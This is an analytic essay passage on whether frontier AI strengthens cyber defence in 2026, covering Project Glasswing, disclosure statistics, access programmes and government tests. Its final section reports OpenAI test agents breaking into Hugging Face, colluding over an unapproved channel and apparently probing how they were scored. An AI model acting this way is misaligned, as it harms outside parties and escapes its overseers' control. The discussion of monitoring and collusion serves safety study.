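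The review also says that much is still unknown about how to shift the balance towards safety, since tools built for defence can affect it unpredictably. Governments and investors therefore have to judge whether a defensive tool will do more good than harm before anyone knows what new kinds of harm it makes possible.

History does not settle whether a head start for defenders lasts. One argument that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes relies on a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that such deaths do not measure the balance, since countries might fight less because attack is hard or because each fears what the other could do. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* goes further and argues that technologies do not inherently favour attack or defence, because so much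 depends on strategy and politics. Missile defences, for instance, can make war more likely. It still calls some defensive work very promising, especially in biotechnology, if people do it carefully and on a large enough scale.

In software, people can measure part of what they don't know by running a new AI model on a program that an older one has already searched thoroughly, and counting the flaws the older one missed. That would replace the invented 10 percent with a measured figure, though only for the new model, not for later ones. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a contagious disease.

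## What the cyber defence programmes of 2026 show

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give some defenders a head start. Selected organisations got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models. Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available. The twelve launch partners, which included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself, searched their own programs and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. IBM joined in May, and roughly 150 others followed in June.

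### How many flaws the firms disclosed

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measured the effect from public records. Most disclosed software flaws receive an identifier in an international list, which records the date, the affected product and often the finder. Mosk took all 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 from a Chinese national database. The study compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese-controlled companies to use any of its models, so none of the 267 could have joined Glasswing.

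Mosk's comparison assumes only that the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing, not that the groups disclose similar numbers of flaws. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month on top of an average of 29. High-impact flaws rose two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a test can confirm, for example by crashing the program. The typical delay between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were publishing new discoveries rather than clearing a backlog.

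Mosk checked the result in several ways. When he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm changed little. He also looked for signs that China had begun to hold back disclosures, which would have exaggerated the difference, and found none. Adding nine Russian firms left the estimate unchanged, but this is a weak check because they had only ten flaws between them all year.

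The rise was only about 40 percent, and less certain, when measured against 26 large firms from outside China. Mosk had to end that comparison in May, before most of the rise, because some of the 26 may have received the model in June. Oracle, one of the 26, went from about 28 flaws a month before the launch to more than 700 a month between June and September. Anthropic has not named the organisations that joined in June, so the records can't show whether Oracle was using Mythos.

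It is also unclear how much of the rise came from Mythos. After getting access to the model, the average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to publishing 32. This increase is the most direct evidence of the model's effect, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, so some of these newcomers may have used better public AI tools on well-known products.

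Established outside researchers shifted their work towards other companies' code. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the rest is a response to Glasswing, companies without the model also benefited slightly from Glasswing.

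### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Every disclosure also reveals a weakness to attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. The table gives the fall for each comparison, with the pre-launch share in brackets. "Unclear" marks a fall that could be due to chance.

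| Compared with | Within one month | Within three months | By the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | 0.9 (1.4%) | 0.8 (1.7%), unclear | 0.8 (1.2%) |
| 26 large firms elsewhere | 0.6 (1.6%), unclear | 1.2 (1.9%) | 0.9 (1.4%) |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. Suppose firms used to disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. If firms now disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to about 0.6 percent. That fall of 0.8 percentage points is nearly all of the 0.9 that Mosk measured.

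The number of exploited flaws among those disclosed by Glasswing firms did not change relative to the 26 large firms. Attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws from each month's disclosures within three months, both before and after the launch. The Glasswing firms therefore seem to have published many more flaws without giving attackers much that they could use in that time. However, the number of flaws with public exploit code (a working demonstration of how to use the flaw) rose by about two thirds, which gave attackers more to work with.

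These numbers are too small for Mosk to rule out a moderate change in exploited flaws, though he can rule out a doubling. Disclosures rose by about two thirds in the same comparison, so he may not be able to rule out that attackers exploited the extra flaws at the old rate. The fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited is evidence against this, but he calls it "suggestive rather than established".

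The table's last column covers zero-days that attackers were already using at the time of disclosure. Their share fell by 60 to 70 percent, but this too can happen without any change in attacks. Firms often learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack. Flaws found by searching code have usually not been exploited yet, so finding many more of them will almost always lower the share.

The number of zero-days used in attacks has stayed at about four a month. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, it should fall, as it does in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a head start. But Mosk points out that attackers had probably prepared before the launch most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and that with so few cases even a large fall would be hard to see in six months.

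### Fixing what the models find

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. Large software makers fixed flaws reported by one independent programme as quickly as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The main Linux distributors still typically passed on fixes within a day.

But Mosk could measure only flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months, though that total may include flaws found by partners outside his sample.

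The backlog is clearer in small projects. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help volunteers who maintain open-source software. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October the programme had 1,995 findings in 68 projects. Its engineers had written fixes for 679, and maintainers had accepted 466. Two thirds of the findings were still waiting for a fix, though not every finding is a serious flaw. Trail of Bits also found 21 new faults in more than 130 accepted changes, but none of the faults broke a security protection.

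Some maintainers saw little benefit. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, called the launch of Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". R&D World reports that the model found one confirmed, low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, fewer problems than earlier AI tools had found.

Earlier tools had already searched curl, so few flaws may have been left to find. His report is therefore a small example of the test described earlier, in which a newer model searches a program that older ones have covered. In Firefox, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws months after Mozilla had searched the browser with Mythos, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The count is OpenAI's own, and Mozilla may have introduced some of those flaws after that search, but the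 result suggests that a thorough search with one model can leave many flaws for the next one to find.

How people organise the search also matters. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found that just pointing Mythos at a body of code covered very little of it. According to R&D World, the company instead ran about fifty agents at once, each looking for one type of attack in one place. A separate agent, running a different model, tried to disprove every finding and could not report findings of its own. This is similar to Drexler's proposal to use narrow tasks and critics with different training. But Cloudflare used the arrangement to catch honest mistakes, so its success does not show that it would catch deception.

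The best evidence that a fix stopped actual attacks comes from Poland. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the Polish cyber response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network routers. The team confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had observed. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real devices, so the AI sped up their work rather than replacing them.

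### Who should have access

Developers who want to give defenders a head start must decide who counts as one. Anthropic began with a few large organisations, while OpenAI accepted many more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI started in February 2026. In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave vetted researchers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that defenders should have wide access to such abilities, with more access for those OpenAI can better trust and check.

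OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has a "Blue" tier for general defence and a "Red" tier for authorised security research with more advanced models. The company has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to essential services and organisations with little money. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* mentions water, electricity, local government and banking, where small teams often look after old and complicated systems. These are the late adopters that a head start helps least. Cheaper access will help them find flaws, but somebody still has to install the fixes.

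On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a wider plan, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It says there is now a "defender's window", a limited time in which to give defenders advanced AI and strengthen protections before powerful attack tools become widely available. The plan also covers safeguards on the models, more modern security and stronger public institutions. The defender's window is the same idea as a head start, so the plan does not address Yudkowsky's worry about the developer's own next model.

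Restricting access to a model makes attackers less likely to get it, but also leaves more defenders without its help. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to do real harm. If so, keeping the best model from them prevents only part of the danger. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

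Glasswing also left out whole countries. Mosk compares Anthropic's ban on Chinese and Russian companies to an export control, because it leaves their software less secure than that of firms with access. A programme meant to make the world hard to attack would eventually have to cover those countries too, because a misaligned AI could use a Chinese router as easily as an American one.

### What British agencies saw in attacks and tests

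Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers used cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. They exploited old flaws rather than new ones, but could try them faster, more persistently and more cheaply than before.

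The NCSC's annual review, published in November, supports this. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that no AI use seen in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Even state-linked groups often got in through flaws their victims could already have fixed. Glasswing helps against undiscovered flaws but does little for an organisation that has not installed last year's updates.

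AISI tests what models could do if they tried, using simulated networks. The results improved quickly over the year:

- In April, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack described earlier, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders.
- In May, a newer version did so in 6 of 10. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's caution that these results don't show how models would perform against defended business systems.
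- By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest test, in every run they completed. This network had stronger security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in.

After the December result, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, issued a warning in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he advised organisations to take systems off the internet that do not need to be there, deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and be able to isolate and restore a compromised system. Haigh admitted that this advice was not new but said it had become more urgent.

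He also described the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated network was not a perfect copy of a real one. The result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Fixing flaws within hours can be risky. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's security chief, warned that teams who release fixes faster than they can test them create worse faults than the ones they repair. He preferred to divide networks so that a flaw in one part doesn't give attackers access to the rest, which works even if defenders haven't found the flaw.

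OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, so the same network withstood one generation of AI but failed against the next in every completed run. This illustrates Yudkowsky's concern that success against weaker systems may give no warning of failure against stronger ones. But no AI was defending the network, so the test doesn't settle whether weaker AI can hold off stronger AI. AISI could test this more directly by having last year's models defend a network against this year's.

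Glasswing does not show whether weaker AI systems can defend against stronger ones either, because the defenders had the stronger model. On ExploitBench, an American government test of how well models turn flaws into working attacks, Mythos scored 57. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about 40, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21. Mosk's study shows what large, well-funded firms do with a head start of a few months. Mosk writes that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the two sides' relative abilities.

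### The attack on Hugging Face

The strong AI was the attacker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

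Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own systems. OpenAI was only starting to contain the agents a week after the attack ended. These dates do not show how soon Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, or whether AI tools helped it notice. The attack is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's control of its agents than about what AI can add to a defence.

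A head start helps only if the people who have the strong model also control it. OpenAI had better access to these agents than anyone else and could have used equally capable models to watch them, but that did not prevent the attack. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. Such underestimates are also a problem for Carlsmith's sweet spot, because developers can stay within a safe range of capability only if they know how capable their systems are.

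The attack also bears on Drexler's argument about collusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Drexler's designs rely on narrow channels between systems, but these agents found a wide one. He could answer that OpenAI had not built the test to prevent collusion, and that a design with different models and proven barriers would do better. But OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents supports his critics, who had doubted that developers could do this in practice.

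METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scoring them. They were not trying to seize power or cause lasting damage, so the limited harm is little evidence of how well Hugging Face, or anyone else, would cope with an AI with those aims. A hostile system would have more reason to hide and to prepare for attempts to stop it.

The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has since included a simulation of the July incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training and added monitoring for misaligned or rule-breaking behaviour. The simulation can teach a model not to repeat that attack. Whether OpenAI would discover a different attack in less than a week depends on the monitoring, which has to detect behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.
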